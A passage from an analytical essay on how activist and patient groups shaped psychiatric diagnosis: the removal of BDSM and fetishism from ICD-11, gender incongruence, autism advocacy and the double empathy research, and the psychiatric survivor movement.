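The ICD's tenth edition, which WHO member states approved in 1990, was harsher on unusual sexual tastes than the DSM. It defined sadomasochism as a preference for sexual activity involving bondage, pain or humiliation, and a clinician could diagnose it whenever such activity was a person's most important source of stimulation, even if the person was not distressed. This contradicted the manual's principle that "social deviance or conflict alone, without personal dysfunction" is not a mental disorder. The label could also do harm outside the clinic. A Polish man wrote to the Norwegian group Revise F65 that his former wife had tried to take their child from him, and that he had to see several sexologists and psychiatrists to prove he was normal.

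In 1997 Norway's national LGBT organisation set up a committee called Revise F65, after the ICD chapter the committee wanted to change. Its leading members were Svein Skeid, a physiotherapist, and Odd Reiersøl, a psychologist. Denmark had already removed sadomasochism from its national list of diagnoses in 1995. Sweden removed sadomasochism, fetishism and fetishistic transvestism in 2009, followed by Norway in 2010 and Finland in 2011.

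Revise F65's *WHO takes bdsm and fetishism off the sick list* (2018) gives the group's own account of what happened next. In 2009 Geoffrey Reed, who was responsible for this part of the revision at the WHO, commissioned a report from the group. They sent him three pages, and he asked for more evidence. On 11 November 2011 they sent a 50-page research summary, which argued that sadomasochism differs from sexual violence. Reed replied the next day that the timing was perfect, because the revision committee was about to hold its first meeting on the reports.

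Much of the group's 2009 case did not depend on anyone's description of their sex life. Revise F65's *ICD Revision White Paper* reported that nobody had submitted the codes in question to the Norwegian Patient Register in 2007 or 2008, so they were evidently not helping doctors treat anyone. A person whose fetish was taking over her life could instead receive an ordinary diagnosis such as obsessive-compulsive disorder. The paper also criticised the ICD for failing to distinguish consensual sadomasochism from violence, and for referring to distress without taking account of stigma, which can make people ashamed of themselves even when the activity is harmless.

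The paper was advocacy and sometimes overreached. It put fetishists and sadomasochists at perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the population, while a representative Australian survey found that 1.8 percent of sexually active people had engaged in such practices (often called BDSM) in the previous year. These figures measure different things, but the higher one needed more support than the paper gave it, and the argument would have been just as good with the lower one.

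In June 2018 the WHO published the ICD-11 without fetishism, fetishistic transvestism or sadomasochism. The leader of the Norwegian organisation gave Skeid's committee much of the credit and said its recommendations had been "entirely taken into account".

The working group had published its reasons a year earlier. In *Proposals for Paraphilic Disorders in the International Classification of Diseases*, Krueger, Reed and colleagues (2017) argue that the ICD exists to help governments count illnesses and provide care, so it should not include private behaviour that harms nobody and needs no treatment. They add that studies of people who practise consensual sadomasochism in the community have not linked it with poor psychological or social functioning, and that the labels stigmatise people without benefiting public health.

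These reasons overlap a good deal with the Norwegians' case. Krueger and colleagues cite an article by Reiersøl and Skeid, including its suggestion that distress might come from social disapproval, and they treat the Nordic removals as a clear criticism of the ICD. So the Norwegians' claim to have had influence is credible. But the working group also received proposals from scientific societies and other organisations, and the DSM had required distress or impairment for these diagnoses since 1994. The Norwegians had also argued that ordinary psychiatric diagnoses were enough, but the working group kept a residual category for some people whose tastes involve only themselves or consenting adults.

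### Consent, injury and the source of distress

The ICD-11 proposals divide unusual patterns of arousal mainly by whether they involve people who do not or cannot consent. The named disorders are exhibitionistic, voyeuristic, pedophilic, frotteuristic (touching or rubbing against strangers) and coercive sexual sadism disorder. Each requires a sustained and intense pattern of arousal that the person has acted on or is markedly distressed by. A sexual offence alone is not enough for a diagnosis, since many offenders act on impulse or opportunity without such a pattern.

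A voyeur who has acted on his urges therefore has a disorder, even if he says he is happy. He may be telling the truth, but his happiness doesn't show whether the woman he watched consented. By contrast, a masochist who says he wants his partner to tie him up is the person whose consent is in question.

For solitary and consensual practices, one of the two circumstances in which a clinician may still diagnose a disorder is a significant risk of injury or death, as when people restrict their breathing for arousal, or when consensual sadism causes injuries that need medical treatment. The danger must follow directly and immediately from the practice, so a higher chance of catching an infection does not count. Under this rule, a clinician may overrule an adult who stands by his choice. A person who strangles himself knows better than anyone whether he enjoys it, but he has no special knowledge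 of how likely it is to kill him. That is a good reason to warn him, but it is less clear why it gives him a mental disorder. Base jumpers also risk their lives and are not diagnosed with one, and the Norwegian white paper had remarked that nobody calls them or bullfighters perverse.

The other circumstance is marked distress about the arousal pattern, provided the distress "is not simply a consequence of rejection or feared rejection" by others. This proviso directly fixes the distress criterion. Someone who is unhappy only because his wife is disgusted by his fetish has no paraphilic disorder. He can still get counselling, and if he is clinically depressed, his doctor should diagnose depression.

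The repair requires clinicians to make a judgement they often lack the evidence for. A man whose parents taught him to despise his fetish may live alone, keep it secret and face no rejection from anyone, yet go on despising it. The clause mentions rejection by other people, and it is unclear whether it also covers his own rejection of the fetish, which he learned from his parents. Asking him may not settle the matter, since he might sincerely say that the fetish is wrong and that his view has nothing to do with anyone else.

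Some critics wanted the working group to go further and remove every paraphilic disorder, leaving sexual offences to the courts. The group refused, arguing that harm to non-consenting people is a public health matter and that treatment can reduce offending. It also noted that several countries detain certain sex offenders after their prison sentences, and that the courts have upheld this only where the offender has a mental disorder. The detention argument is a reason for caution about changing the manual whether or not these conditions are disorders, so it does not show that they are.

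The DSM-5 differs from the ICD-11 in still naming fetishistic, transvestic and sexual masochism disorders, all of which depend on distress or impairment.

### Gender incongruence

Unlike gay activists, many transgender people sought hormones or surgery, and in most countries health services require a diagnosis before they will provide such treatment. Simply deleting the category would have removed the stigma of a psychiatric label, but quite possibly access to care as well.

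The ICD-10 listed "transsexualism" among the mental disorders. The ICD-11 replaced it with "gender incongruence", a marked and persistent mismatch between a person's experienced gender and the sex assigned to them at birth, and put it in a new chapter on conditions related to sexual health. Under the draft guidelines, a diagnosis in adolescents and adults required at least two of four features lasting several months: a strong dislike of their sex characteristics because these do not match their experienced gender, a strong desire to be rid of them, a strong desire for the characteristics of their experienced gender, and a strong desire to be treated as a member of it. A clinician can learn of these mainly by asking, so the diagnosis depends mostly on what the patient says, whereas an asexual patient's word removes a diagnosis.

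Reed and colleagues did not think stigma alone justified moving gender incongruence out of the chapter on mental disorders, since every mental disorder carries some stigma. They argued that the psychiatric label was also keeping transgender people from care. Insurers often refused to pay for transition-related services, and the label encouraged the belief that only psychiatrists could treat these patients. Many people took hormones without medical supervision.

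The DSM-5 kept its own version, gender dysphoria, as a mental disorder and requires significant distress or impairment for a diagnosis. The ICD-11 requires neither. Its working group thought that distress is common but often comes from other people, and that some young transgender people in supportive surroundings want treatment even though they are not distressed.

To test that view, researchers including Reed ran a field study in Mexico City in 2014. They approached 260 transgender adults at a public clinic and interviewed 250, 81 percent of whom had been assigned male at birth. Participants recalled a period in adolescence and described their feelings about their bodies and gender, their distress, any disruption to their family, social and school or working lives, and any rejection or violence they had experienced.

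Distress related to gender identity affected 83 percent of participants, who rated it at 80 on average on a scale from 0 to 100. In regression models, social rejection was associated with 2.3 to 8.2 times the odds of distress or disruption, depending on the outcome, and violence with 2.0 to 4.0 times the odds. Asking to be treated as a different gender was the only sign of incongruence that predicted any of these outcomes, and it predicted only disruption at school or work.

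This is good evidence that rejection matters, and the 17 percent who reported no distress show that distress is not an inevitable part of being transgender. It is much weaker evidence that incongruence itself causes no distress. Everyone in the sample was transgender and attending a clinic, so the participants probably differed much less in incongruence than in how others had treated them. That would make any effect of incongruence hard to detect, just as smoking would not predict who develops lung cancer in a group where everyone smokes twenty cigarettes a day. Participants were also recalling events often many years old, and people who remember a time as miserable may remember more rejection in it.

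Patients elsewhere have explained their distress differently. *Descriptive Study of Transgender Youth Receiving Health Care* reports on 24 young people at a clinic in southern Brazil, all of whom said they had felt intense distress. Twenty-two attributed it to the conflict between their body and their gender, and only two to stigma. However, five of the eight who had dropped out of school blamed other people's reactions for their leaving.

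The Brazilian sample is tiny, and people who want a clinic to change their bodies have reason to emphasise their bodies as the source of their distress, though they may be right. Neither their word nor the Mexican regression can show whether they would feel the same distress in a society that treated them differently. The two studies are compatible if the body is a source of distress for most patients and rejection makes that distress worse for some.

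Critics who would keep gender incongruence among the mental disorders can therefore point out that most patients in both studies had been seriously distressed. They can also ask why something that need not involve distress or impairment is a medical condition at all. The working group answers that these people need health services, which require a code. The ICD already covers pregnancy on similar terms. This explains why gender incongruence has a code, but it does not show that the distress comes from outside the condition.

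Other critics think the change did not go far enough. *Good news but not enough*, by the transgender advocacy group GATE, welcomed progress on the revision but called for a continued struggle against "exclusionary medico-legal classifications". The sharpest dispute was over the draft's decision to keep a diagnosis of gender incongruence of childhood, although children do not receive medical treatment for it before puberty. Opponents argued that a label without treatment brings only stigma, and that if a child's problems come from bullying, diagnosing the child blames the victim. The working group kept the diagnosis so that children and their families could get psychological support and help at school.

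It also wanted to alert clinicians that childhood gender identity can change. In the studies then available, most children diagnosed under the older, looser DSM-IV criteria grew up to be gay adults who were not transgender, and nobody had a valid way to predict how an individual child's identity would develop. The ICD-11 draft therefore set stricter criteria, including that the incongruence had lasted at least two years. Even if a child accurately reports how they feel about their gender now, that may not reliably predict what they will want at twenty.

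Transgender people disagreed among themselves about the childhood diagnosis. *Gender Incongruence of Childhood* surveyed 628 people, mostly transgender people and their partners or relatives, in the Netherlands, Belgium and the United Kingdom. If the diagnosis left the mental disorders chapter, 42.9 percent of the transgender respondents wanted it removed from the ICD altogether, and 33.6 percent wanted it to stay. According to *Gender Incongruence of Adolescence and Adulthood*, which drew on the same survey, only a few respondents wanted to remove the adult diagnosis entirely, and most preferred its new name to "transsexualism".

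A French study for the ICD-11 asked 72 transgender participants what term they would choose. Many suggested "trans" or "transition", and few chose anything like "incongruence", but their answers went unused. Baleige, Guernut and Denis (2022) returned to these answers in *Trans Expertise and the Revision and Translation of ICD-11* and argued that the revision process itself discriminated against the people it consulted.

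The ICD-11 came into effect in January 2022, but countries adopt it at their own pace. American health services were still using a national version of the ICD-10 in 2025 and 2026. That version still classes the old gender identity diagnoses as mental disorders, and DSM-5-TR still lists gender dysphoria. Keeping a diagnosis has not always preserved access to care. In January 2025 a US executive order directed federal agencies to stop supporting medical transition for anyone under 19, including patients who have the diagnosis.

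## Autism and the neurodiversity movement

Like many transgender patients, most autistic activists have wanted to keep their diagnosis but change what others conclude from it. They have partly succeeded. The DSM and the ICD still class autism as a disorder, but some clinicians and researchers now judge autistic behaviour differently, and the DSM's criteria include wording close to what autistic people proposed.

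### A speech to parents

In 1993 the autistic activist Jim Sinclair told parents at a conference in Toronto not to grieve over their autistic children. *Don't Mourn for Us* (Sinclair, 1993), the essay based on the talk, argued that these parents were mourning a normal child they had expected but who had never existed. Sinclair described autism as "a way of being" that coloured every perception and thought, so nobody could take it away and leave the same person. Parents who wished their child were not autistic were, in Sinclair's view, wishing for a different child, and autistic people heard that wish when parents prayed for a cure.

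Sinclair's essay became a founding text of neurodiversity, the view that conditions such as autism are variations among human minds, not simply defects. Sinclair wrote that autistic people needed their parents' help, and that the tragedy was that the world had no place for them.

Sinclair could speak with authority about how talk of a cure sounds to an autistic person. The claim that autism is inseparable from the person is philosophical, and another autistic person could reject it without being wrong about their own experience. Sinclair had less authority to tell parents that their grief had nothing to do with autism, because the parents knew more about their grief than Sinclair did. In the essay, Sinclair also spoke for children who might never talk and might need full-time care all their lives, and critics of the movement have since asked what entitles someone like Sinclair to do that.

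### Why activists defended the diagnosis

Ari Ne'eman and Scott Robertson later founded the Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN), an organisation run by autistic people. It lobbied the American Psychiatric Association from 2009 to 2012, while the association was preparing the DSM-5. Ne'eman led the campaign, and Steven Kapp, who went on to lead the study of stimming, handled the research. They describe the campaign in *Lobbying autism's diagnostic revision in the DSM-5* (Kapp and Ne'eman, 2019). They had an interest in presenting it as a success, but members of the association's work group on autism have confirmed important parts of their account.

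Gay people lost nothing they needed when homosexuality was deleted from the manual, but autistic Americans would have lost a good deal if autism had been deleted. A diagnosis could give them access to special education, disability services, income support and legal protection at work, and it helped some of them make sense of a lifetime of isolation. Ne'eman thought that people who told the work group they had "a condition, not a disorder" were trying to say "disability, not disease". On this view, a person can need help without being ill, and the help doesn't have to aim to make them look less autistic.

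ASAN was more worried that the new manual would exclude people. In January 2012 *The New York Times* reported a preliminary study suggesting that about 75% of people diagnosed with Asperger's syndrome would no longer qualify as autistic. The figure was about 85% for people with PDD-NOS, a diagnosis for those who did not fit the other categories. Catherine Lord, a psychologist in the work group, objected that the data came from the 1990s and did not match the questions in the new criteria, according to The Transmitter's *Debate remains over changes in DSM-5 a decade on*.

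The work group planned to merge these two diagnoses with "autistic disorder", because clinicians applied the three labels inconsistently and the same person might receive several over a lifetime. Many people with Asperger's syndrome objected. Michael John Carley, who ran an organisation for them, said on the radio that it would be hard to share a label with "somebody who might have to wear adult diapers".

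Ne'eman and Kapp supported the merger, though both had Asperger's diagnoses. They knew of services that accepted people with one of the three labels and refused others whose needs were just as great. They also saw no reason why the stigma of the word "autism" should fall only on people with more obvious disabilities. Many gay activists had won by setting themselves apart from psychiatric patients, but ASAN refused to set people with Asperger's apart from other autistic people in the same way.

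### What the lobbying changed

Gay activists had disrupted the association's meetings, but ASAN's leaders decided they had no comparable way to apply pressure, so they relied on research and personal contacts. They went to conferences where they knew work group members would be and persuaded some members to share confidential drafts. Ne'eman promised to make only practical and research-based arguments, although he regarded the whole process as political.

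One of ASAN's main concerns was masking, the effort many autistic people make to hide their traits. A clinician who judges only by present behaviour may see no difficulty in an adult who masks well, even if the effort exhausts them. People who learned to cope could then lose the diagnosis, and with it the support that made coping possible. Susan Swedo, who chaired the work group, recalled Ne'eman giving her the example of someone who walks perfectly well with a crutch but still needs it.

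The draft criteria already allowed for symptoms that did not fully show until social demands became too great. In November 2011 ASAN proposed adding "or because of compensatory or coping mechanisms developed over time". In the published criteria, symptoms "may be masked by learned strategies in later life", and clinicians can count traits present "currently or by history". Lord told The Transmitter that it was Ne'eman who had lobbied for that last wording.

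| What ASAN asked for | What the DSM-5 contains |
|---|---|
| A single autism diagnosis | A single diagnosis, as the work group had already planned |
| Recognition of past traits and of masking | Both, in wording close to ASAN's |
| No criteria for "recovery" from autism | No such criteria |
| A requirement of two out of three social communication difficulties | A requirement of all three |
| No severity scale | A scale of support needs, with a warning against using it to decide who gets services |
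| A formal link between autism and the new "social communication disorder" | Two separate diagnoses |

Ne'eman also wanted clinicians to give more weight to what people said about themselves. One work group member disagreed, suspecting that many adults wanted the label to get out of legal, workplace or marital trouble. Ne'eman replied that it was better to include a few people who did not fit than to turn away people who did. They did not settle the matter, which is hard because someone who masks well and someone who is not autistic can look the same to an observer. The manual's explanatory text recommends combining observation with a person's history and other people's reports. It adds that self-report may help, particularly for adults who have no relative to describe their childhood.

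The criteria became somewhat narrower. In the studies that Kapp and Ne'eman cite, between 4% and just over 10% of children who met the old criteria did not meet the new ones, but among children with PDD-NOS the figure was 75%. ASAN's two-out-of-three rule might have prevented some of these losses. In one large study, more than 6.2% of autistic children missed a diagnosis only because of the social communication requirement, and fewer than 1.5% only because of the repetitive behaviour requirement.

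The warning about the severity scale has not always worked either. Australia's disability insurance scheme has treated autism at the lowest level, "requiring support", as usually too mild to qualify a person for its services.

### Repetitive movement

Drafts of the severity scale counted "repetitive motor movements" and "fixated interests" as signs of severity. ASAN feared that therapists would treat anything on the scale as a target, and the work group took both phrases out. The published scale covers restricted and repetitive behaviour in general, so rocking that interferes with a person's life can still raise their rated level.

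Early clinicians thought that autistic people rocked and flapped to shut out the world, and that these movements interfered with their attention. One prominent review traced the onset of the movements to a "self-imposed restricted environment". If that were right, stopping the movements might help a child engage with other people. Some therapists taught children to suppress hand flapping, a practice called "quiet hands". Autistic activists responded with the phrase "loud hands".

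Kapp and colleagues interviewed a man who kept closing his eyes and said this helped him concentrate. In an earlier survey of 100 autistic adults, 72% said they stimmed (made repetitive movements or sounds) to reduce anxiety, and 57% said they did so to reduce overstimulation.

Autistic people could be wrong about what movements such as rocking do for them. A person who rocks when anxious and later feels calmer might have calmed down anyway. Sally, a woman in the study, provides slightly better evidence because she had rarely waved her hands before she saw online videos recommending it. She then began doing it deliberately, in crowded lifts for example, and said it had helped her stave off panic attacks. She could compare life before and after, but she had expected it to work, and she is only one person.

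Another participant, Rose, disliked being seen to stim. She hid her own movements and had taught her students to hide theirs, yet she said that stimming kept her calm and that suppressing it left her "more on edge". Her testimony is hard to attribute to loyalty to a movement, since it gave reasons against her own practice. She still called it abuse for therapists to stop children who were stimming to calm themselves.

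Participants did not defend every stim, and nobody wanted to keep movements that injured them. One man pressed his fingers together until the skin turned leathery. A woman pinched her husband around the nails without noticing, and he had to tell her he was sore.

Kapp and colleagues therefore recommend that therapists treat only harmful stims and otherwise change the surroundings, for instance by reducing noise. Interviews cannot show how children would fare under this policy, because that requires comparing them with children whose therapists suppressed their stims. But according to the same paper, therapies that suppress stims also lack strong evidence of benefit. When a stim harms nobody and people say stopping it is a strain, the therapist should have to show that stopping it does some good.

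### The double empathy problem

Difficulty with social communication, the other main part of the diagnosis, is harder to attribute to one person, because a conversation involves two. Sinclair had told parents that a child who didn't respond to them might not share their system of signals, much as a foreigner might not understand their language. Damian Milton, an autistic researcher, developed this idea into a general hypothesis, the "double empathy problem", in *On the Ontological Status of Autism* (Milton, 2012).

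Milton argued that people who experience the world very differently will misunderstand each other, and that the failure belongs to both. He wrote that non-autistic people often guess wildly wrong about what an autistic person is thinking, but only the autistic person's mistakes count as symptoms. Autistic people may even understand the majority better than the majority understands them, because they have to live among non-autistic people, most of whom have no pressing need to understand anyone autistic.

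He offered no data. Autistic people are well placed to report that others keep misreading them, but less well placed to explain why, since someone with a real deficit in social understanding might also feel misunderstood. The two explanations predict different results. If autistic people communicate poorly in general, two autistic people together should do worst. If the trouble comes from a mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people, mixed pairs should do worst, and two autistic people should do about as well as two non-autistic people.

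Crompton, Ropar and colleagues (2020), in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*, tested this with a version of the game of telephone. They put 72 adults into nine chains of eight people. Three chains were all autistic, three were all non-autistic, and three alternated between autistic and non-autistic people. A researcher read the first person in each chain a surreal story about a bear, containing 30 details, and each person then retold it to the next.

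People in the autistic chains passed on an average of 13.0 details, compared with 12.4 in the non-autistic chains and 8.9 in the mixed chains. People in the mixed chains also reported less rapport with the person who told them the story. Milton's hypothesis predicted these results.

But there were only three chains of each kind, and nobody can pass on a detail they never heard, so one forgetful person near the start lowers every later score in that chain. The researchers analysed the 72 scores as if they were independent. They also reported that information decayed faster in the mixed chains, but their regression coefficients imply that it decayed more slowly. By those coefficients, the mixed chains were about 5.5 details behind the non-autistic chains at the first person and about 1.5 behind by the eighth.

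Much of the gap therefore appeared at the first retelling, and the first person in all three mixed chains was non-autistic. These three people may have had poor memories, or they may have simplified the story for an autistic listener, as the researchers suggested, which would fit Milton's account. When the researchers recalculated each score as a percentage of what the first person in the chain had passed on, the mixed chains still did worst, at 52%, compared with 59% for the non-autistic chains and 64% for the autistic ones. However, the scores within a chain are still not independent after this adjustment.

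The same group then ran a much larger test, *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025). A journal accepted the plan before they collected the data. They arranged 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas into 54 chains of up to six people. Each chain passed on one fictional and one factual passage, and about a third of the participants did not know whether the others in their chain were autistic.

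This time the mixed chains did no worse than the others. The data were more probable under a statistical model that ignored the type of chain than under one that included it, by a factor of about 8 for the fictional story and 125 for the factual passage. The only sign of a difference between groups was that autistic chains lost details of the fictional story slightly faster than non-autistic chains. Nobody had predicted this effect, and it only just reached statistical significance.

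The findings on rapport did not match the hypothesis well either. People in non-autistic chains reported the most rapport, while people in autistic and mixed chains reported about the same amount as each other. On a 500-point scale, storytellers rated their rapport about 33 points lower in autistic chains than in non-autistic ones, and about 36 points lower in mixed chains.

So the larger study does not support the earlier one's central claim, that communication breaks down between autistic and non-autistic people. Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, also found no breakdown when people showed one another how to twist a puzzle into the shape of a dog. However, their 310 participants came from the same project, so the study adds a new task more than an independent sample.

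Crompton and colleagues suggest that their new sample was more varied, and that differences in age, gender or ethnicity may have hidden the effect of mixing autistic and non-autistic people. They also suggest that younger participants may have masked more. Either explanation could be true, but they proposed both after seeing the results. If ordinary differences between people can hide the effect so completely, it may not be very important in tasks of this kind.

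Both studies are evidence against the idea that autistic people are generally bad at conveying information. They provide much less evidence about the difficulties that lead clinicians to diagnose autism, because retelling a story is mostly one-way, unlike a real conversation. A person could do well at the task and still struggle to join a group of colleagues at lunch.

Researchers also disagree about whether the hypothesis is clear enough to test. Livingston and colleagues (2024), in *The double empathy problem*, argue that researchers confuse it with several other ideas, and advise against applying it in clinics yet. Bollen and van Grunsven (2025), in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, reply that mainstream autism research has its own fallacies and injustices and urgently needs the alternative. Even if they are right about mainstream research, the prediction that misreading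 makes conversations between autistic and non-autistic people less effective still failed. Milton's observation that non-autistic people often misread autistic people does have independent support, including experiments in which non-autistic participants struggled to identify autistic people's facial expressions.

### Who speaks for people who cannot

Everyone in the chain experiments could retell a story aloud. The autistic participants in the puzzle study had an average IQ of 116, compared with 110 for the others. Kapp and colleagues recruited partly through residential homes and let participants bring a parent or carer, but their sample still included nobody with severe intellectual disability or minimal language. ASAN's leaders included people with each of the three old diagnoses, but one of these, "autistic disorder", also covered some fluent speakers, so the leaders' diagnoses do not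 show that people who cannot speak had much influence.

Autistic people's interests can conflict. An office worker who hides her autistic traits all day may mainly want colleagues to accept her as she is. A man who hits himself and cannot be left alone may need skilled care at all hours, and his parents may want research into treatments that she would find insulting. If policymakers consult only people like her, they may conclude that autistic people need acceptance and little else. An organisation can sincerely claim to represent all autistic people even though it hears mostly from some of them.

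Some parents and researchers therefore want a separate category of "profound autism", broadly for people who have severe intellectual disability or very little language and who need constant care. Alison Singer, president of the Autism Science Foundation, has suggested going back to a more divided spectrum. Lord told The Transmitter that clinicians now use "autism" to describe "an incredible range" of people. The DSM-5 lets clinicians add that a person has an intellectual impairment, but Lord said nobody uses such long phrases in practice. A short name could make people with profound autism easier to find in research and less likely to be left out of it.

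Opponents of a second label include Mary Doherty, the founder of Autistic Doctors International, who wrote in 2023 of people "weaponizing" the variety among autistic people. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN) still supports a single diagnosis. Zoe Gross, its director of advocacy, said that merging the earlier diagnoses had removed a lot of confusion and much of the variation between clinicians. ASAN's reasons from the DSM-5 campaign also apply here. A second label could concentrate stigma on those who have it, and services could use it to turn away everyone else.

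The argument that clinicians apply a label inconsistently is weaker against "profound autism" than it was against Asperger's syndrome, because clinicians can probably agree more easily on whether someone speaks or needs constant care than on which of three overlapping labels fits. The worry about services is stronger, given what happened in Australia. The case for the new name depends largely on whether it would bring help to people who now go without it or mostly take help away from others.

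A new category would not settle who should speak for the people in it either. Parents have the best claim in many cases, since they know the person's history and see them every day. Parents and autistic self-advocates sometimes agree, as in 2012, when ASAN and the parent-led Autism Society of America jointly urged the work group to define autism broadly. But relatives can misread even someone who can explain herself. Rebecca, one of the adults interviewed about stimming, said her aunt, uncle and grandmother kept trying to stop her flapping, though they had heard the reason "a thousand times". Some parents also put their hopes in facilitated communication, in which a helper supports the person's hand or arm as they type, but controlled tests showed that the words came from the helpers.

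Autistic adults who can speak may still help by suggesting what to look for in those who cannot. If many of them say that noise makes them rock, the carers of a man who cannot speak can make his room quieter and see whether he rocks less. If he does, sensory overload is a more likely cause in his case too. He may still enjoy rocking for other reasons, and his carers cannot learn from changing the noise whether he would choose to stop.

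It is not clear when the dispute over categories will be decided. When the association revised the manual's text in 2022, it made only small clarifications to the entry on autism. About a year later Michael First, a psychiatrist and editorial consultant on the DSM-5, said there were "no plans" for a DSM-6, though anyone may propose a change online for a committee of experts to review. Gross said ASAN would want any new edition to describe autism as autistic people experience it, including problems with movement, such as "getting stuck", that the present criteria leave out.

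## Psychiatric survivors and the dispute over treatment without consent

Psychoanalysts could accuse contented gay men of denial, and people with diagnoses such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder face a more formal version of that charge. Psychiatrists say many people with these diagnoses lack insight, meaning they do not recognise that they are ill, and regard this as part of the illness. If a patient disputes the diagnosis, the doctor may record the dispute as a symptom.

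### What a denial is worth

When a psychiatrist tells a woman that she is manic and needs to be in hospital, she may reply that she is perfectly well. Mania may have stopped her from seeing that she is ill, but almost any healthy person would give the same reply. Her denial is evidence of illness only if ill people deny being ill even more often than healthy people do, and many ill people do not deny it. For *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, Gardner and colleagues (1999) interviewed 433 patients within two days of their admission to two American psychiatric hospitals, and 76% said they needed to be there.

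Lack of insight therefore explains why a denial is weak evidence of health, but does not make it evidence of illness. A denial may still help a psychiatrist diagnose someone already known to be ill. Patients with mood disorders, most of whom were depressed, were much more likely than others to say they needed admission, so a denial makes depression less likely. But the patients who denied needing hospital scored lower on a standard scale of symptom severity, which suggests that some of them had some reason to deny it.

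Researchers, like clinicians, can be too quick to attribute patients' criticism to a lack of insight. Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues (2010), in *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months*, found that people with schizophrenia took a more negative view of their compulsory admission than other patients did, and suggested that this might reflect a lack of insight. But hospital may also have helped these patients less, or staff may have treated them worse. Attributing their views to a lack of insight gives hospitals a reason to dismiss criticism from the patients most likely to need them.

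Still, people do lose insight, and some describe it after they recover. One person with bipolar disorder, quoted in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021), wrote that the same suicidal thoughts return in each episode "and I am convinced they are my true desires". Someone who has had several episodes can compare being ill with being well from their own experience, which no psychiatrist can do for them.

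The possibility of being called deluded also affects what patients are willing to say. In *Subjectivity, Citizenship and Mental Health* (2021), two British researchers who have been patients themselves find it convincing that many activists have avoided challenging the medical model of mental distress for fear of being dismissed as irrational and in denial. If so, a patient's agreement with a diagnosis is also weaker evidence for it than it looks, since patients may have to agree before anyone will listen to them about anything else. When people disbelieve patients because of prejudice about mental patients, philosophers call it testimonial injustice.

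### From Elizabeth Packard to *On Our Own*

In 1868 Elizabeth Packard published the first of several works about the asylum in Jacksonville, Illinois, to which her husband had committed her. Former patients in England had already formed the Alleged Lunatics' Friend Society in 1845. *Activist Sources and the Survivor Movement* (Blayney, 2022) reports that its members came from the elite and that one of its founders was the son of an assassinated prime minister. They lobbied for changes in the lunacy laws and got some people released. As the word "alleged" suggests, they held that they had been wrongly locked up. That argument did little for inmates who were ill but objected to how their keepers treated them.

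Clifford Beers, a young American businessman, spoke as someone who had been ill. After several episodes of confusion and agitation, he wrote *A Mind That Found Itself*, which condemned the abuse of patients and led to an influential national organisation. But he needed leading psychiatrists to support the organisation, and he gradually toned down his criticism of them.

The modern movement began around 1970, mostly among people who had never heard of these predecessors. Between 1970 and 1972 former patients founded groups in Portland, New York, Boston, San Francisco and Vancouver, and a Mental Patients Union followed in London in 1973. Many activists later called themselves psychiatric survivors, meaning current or former patients who organise against treatment they experienced as harmful or coercive.

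One of them, Judi Chamberlin, became depressed at 21 after a miscarriage. In 1966 she spent time in several psychiatric institutions in New York, partly against her will, and found only the psychotherapy helpful, according to Biapsy's *Chamberlin, Judi*. She joined a patients' group in 1971. Her book *On Our Own* (1978) described the early groups and set out principles for patient-run services.

In *The Ex-Patients' Movement*, her later history of these groups, Chamberlin explains why many of them excluded professionals. Groups that let professionals in soon gave up their more radical aims, and the few members who had never been patients ended up in charge. Among themselves, former patients compared their life stories and noticed that problems they had thought personal were common. They also agreed to treat a member's anger at the mental health system as legitimate and not as a symptom, so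 a person could complain at a meeting without making herself look sicker.

The groups were also a biased sample of patients. Chamberlin wrote that people usually joined because of bad experiences with treatment, so the groups heard less from people whom treatment had helped.

### Why officials began to listen

American officials did begin to listen to former patients. By the time Chamberlin wrote her history in 1990, some patient-run groups had budgets of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and patients later gained seats on state mental health councils. Chamberlin credited the activists' persistence. They had packed the public hearings of a presidential commission on mental health, whose 1978 report acknowledged that people valued alternatives to medical services. They had also insisted on attending a series of federal conferences, where she believed nobody would otherwise have considered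 funding patient-run programmes.

The historian Nancy Tomes gives a less heroic explanation in *The patient as a policy factor* (2006), where she describes the growing attention to patients as "largely a consequence, not a cause" of the restructuring of mental health care. Over several decades, American authorities moved patients out of the large mental hospitals without providing properly for them elsewhere. This left officials with a crisis, little money and a strong interest in cheap remedies. In *From outsiders to insiders* (2011), Tomes argues that during this downsizing patients gained a hearing they had been denied in more prosperous times. Something similar happened in Britain, where the turn towards markets from the late 1970s brought official talk of consumer rights in public services. This was not quite what the activists had asked for, but it gave them access to policy discussions.

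The two explanations are compatible, since officials looking for cheap ideas were unlikely to adopt those of people who were not there to propose them. But if Tomes is right, the movement's success in policy is poor evidence that its claims were true. An official can fund a patient-run drop-in centre because it costs less than a ward, without deciding whether psychiatrists had misjudged the people who use it. By the same reasoning, earlier officials' disregard for patients is no evidence that the patients were wrong. Tomes also notes that most people who use specialist mental health services still call themselves patients, not consumers or survivors, so the activists' views may not be typical.

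### Voices and electroconvulsive therapy

Patients changed the evidence in two areas. One was hearing voices, which psychiatrists have generally treated as a symptom of psychosis. The Dutch psychiatrist Marius Romme and his colleague Sandra Escher worked with people who hear voices and live well with them. As with Hooker's volunteers, a small number of such people is enough to refute the claim that hearing voices is always disabling.

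Accounts from contented voice hearers cannot establish how many voice hearers live well, or that a man whose voices order him to kill himself would be safe without treatment. But they let researchers compare contented voice hearers with distressed ones, a comparison that a clinic cannot supply. If both groups describe similar voices, the difference between them may lie in how they respond to the voices or in how other people respond to the hearers. In Britain, voice hearers formed their own organisation, the Hearing Voices Network, where they could make such comparisons themselves.

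The other area was electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), in which doctors pass an electric current through an anaesthetised patient's brain to cause a seizure, usually to treat severe depression. The Royal College of Psychiatrists used to tell patients that over 80% of ECT patients were satisfied and that any memory loss was not clinically important. *Patients' perspectives on electroconvulsive therapy* (Rose, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2003) checked these claims against 35 reports of patients' views. Clinicians produced 26 of the reports, and patients carried out or helped with the other nine. The review came from a unit at London's Institute of Psychiatry that specialises in research by people who have used mental health services.

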